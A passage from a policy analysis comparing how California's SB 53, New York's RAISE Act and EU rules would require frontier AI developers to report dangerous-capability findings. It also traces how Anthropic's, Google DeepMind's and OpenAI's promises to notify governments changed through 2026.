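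New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will add less. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. Both laws therefore leave the same gap between publishing a finding and notifying a government.

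The main differences concern incidents, which developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office will also enforce parts of the act against large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final text keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, but drops the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

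California and New York may both let developers meet a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own. New York would still get copies of the incident reports, according to the provisions reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California may accept a federal standard under which it would receive no incident reports.

### The four releases under the 2026 rules

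The table below treats each release as if it had happened in December 2026 with the same findings, assuming the model exceeded the computing thresholds and was available in both California and the EU.

| Release and finding | SB 53 transparency report | SB 53 incident report | EU Model Report | RAISE Act | Duty to notify the US or UK government of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: could not rule out CBRN-3 | Yes | No | Yes | Not yet in force | None |
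| ChatGPT Agent: treated as High capability | Yes, if it is new or substantially modified | No | Yes, if it is a separate model | Not yet in force | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: at the alert threshold | Very likely | No | Very likely | Not yet in force | None |
| GPT-5: treated as High capability | Yes | No | Yes | Not yet in force | None |

ChatGPT Agent is the least certain case because it belongs to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had already released. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe in its own framework how it decides when a modified model needs a new report. OpenAI could hardly have denied that a model it was treating as High for the first time had changed substantially. But a company making a smaller update might use its own definition of a substantial change to avoid publishing.

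The table is based on the findings made in 2025, but Deep Think's test results might not lead to the same finding today. Under Google DeepMind's revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert threshold even though it did at least as well as Deep Think on some biology tests. SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose those thresholds. A model with Deep Think's scores could therefore appear in a transparency report with no biological alert.

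### A release like Claude Opus 4, step by step

Suppose that Anthropic plans to release a model on 1 December 2026 and that its tests produce the same results as in May 2025. During training, the company sees that the model will exceed 10^25 operations, so it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It has not tested the model yet, so it has no biological risk findings to report.

In mid-November, participants who planned a weapon with the model's help score 2.53 times as high as the control group. The experts reviewing the results cannot agree that the model is safely below the threshold, and the chief executive decides to apply the ASL-3 protections. None of the rules sets a deadline that starts that day. If a quarterly summary for California is due then, it need only cover the risk from Anthropic's internal use of its models.

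On 1 December, Anthropic publishes a system card that summarises the trial and the decision, which meets its duty in California. Around the same date, it sends the European AI Office a confidential Model Report with fuller results and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. American and British officials have the public card, plus whatever CAISI and UK AISI learned by testing the model or directly from the company.

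If an outside researcher found a jailbreak in January that extracted dangerous biological instructions, and Anthropic fixed it, no incident report would be due in California or New York as long as nobody had been hurt. New York's law will have taken effect by then.

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy would most likely also have required the company to notify a US government entity. Under written obligations alone, a US official would therefore be entitled to less from Anthropic in December 2026 than in May 2025, although the public would be entitled to more.

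### What became of the companies' promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Its governance section has no equivalent of the 2025 commitment to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity", though it keeps several neighbouring commitments, including the yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic calls the new version a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate post for the changes, but does not list the removal of the notification commitment. Williams and Freund do not mention the removal either in their review of the changes, which focuses on Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause development.

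Anthropic has not restored the clause. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains no promise to notify a government about a model. The closest wording concerns models that could substitute for the world-leading specialists needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. For these, Anthropic will identify the most worrying threats, write policy recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and "share this content with policymakers". Anthropic could give this advice about a type of threat without saying which model had prompted it.

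The new policy keeps the threshold that concerned Anthropic in 2025 almost word for word, though the threshold now covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that reach it, but the same finding would no longer lead to a notice to the government.

Anthropic has replaced the clause with a commitment to publish more. It now promises a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, which must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. It must also publish an analysis of each model it releases that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. Officials may learn more from these documents than from a one-line notice, but they will get them at the same time as everyone else, and the public versions may be redacted.

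The change is more serious for models that Anthropic does not release. In 2025, the company expected that it would "likely instead share evaluation details" about such models with the US government. Under version 3.4, a Risk Report covers an internal model only if the model could pose much greater risks than earlier models from misalignment (acting against its developer's intentions) or from automating research. A worrying biological result alone does not meet this test, so the policy might not require Anthropic to tell the public or any government about an unreleased model that raised serious biological concern.

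One could reasonably argue that the notice had become less useful. The US government has known since May 2025 that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections, so a new notice for every later model might have become a formality. That argument is weaker for the threshold on novel weapons, where a first notice would matter a great deal. Anthropic can also still inform the government voluntarily, so the loss of the promise is not evidence that it has stopped doing so.

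| Company | Position in mid-2025 | Later wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" | No such clause in version 3.4 (July 2026) | Dropped |
| Google DeepMind | Aims to share information on an unmitigated, material risk once a model reaches a CCL | Essentially the same conditions in version 3.0 (September 2025) | Kept |
| OpenAI | No clause in the April 2025 framework | – | No promise to keep or drop |

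SB 53 could have made a clause promising to notify a government legally enforceable, whereas in 2025 only Anthropic could enforce its own. A large developer must now comply with the safety framework it publishes under the law, and can be fined if it does not. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It said the new framework covers risk assessment, mitigations, protection of model weights and response to safety incidents, but did not mention notifying a government that a model had reached a threshold.

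In the same post, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That is true of the practices the law adopted, such as publishing a framework and a system card. The law did not adopt government notice, and Anthropic dropped that practice within about two months of the law taking effect.

Google DeepMind's clause would be hard to enforce even if the company relied on its Frontier Safety Framework to comply with SB 53, because the clause commits the company only to "aim" to share information.

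### Agreements with the institutes and the 2026 system cards

The companies may have made other promises in unpublished agreements. CAISI's May 2026 agreement with Google DeepMind gives that company a formal channel to the US government, like those Anthropic and OpenAI already had. A testing agreement does not in itself require a company to report its own conclusions about a model, but a confidential term could.

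System cards may not show whether a developer informed a government either. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how third-party evaluators were involved, but not to say whether they told a government what they had concluded. A company could give formal notice, leave it out of the card and still comply. The GPT-5.5 card's heading on biological safeguards names no government, but this is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI told officials.
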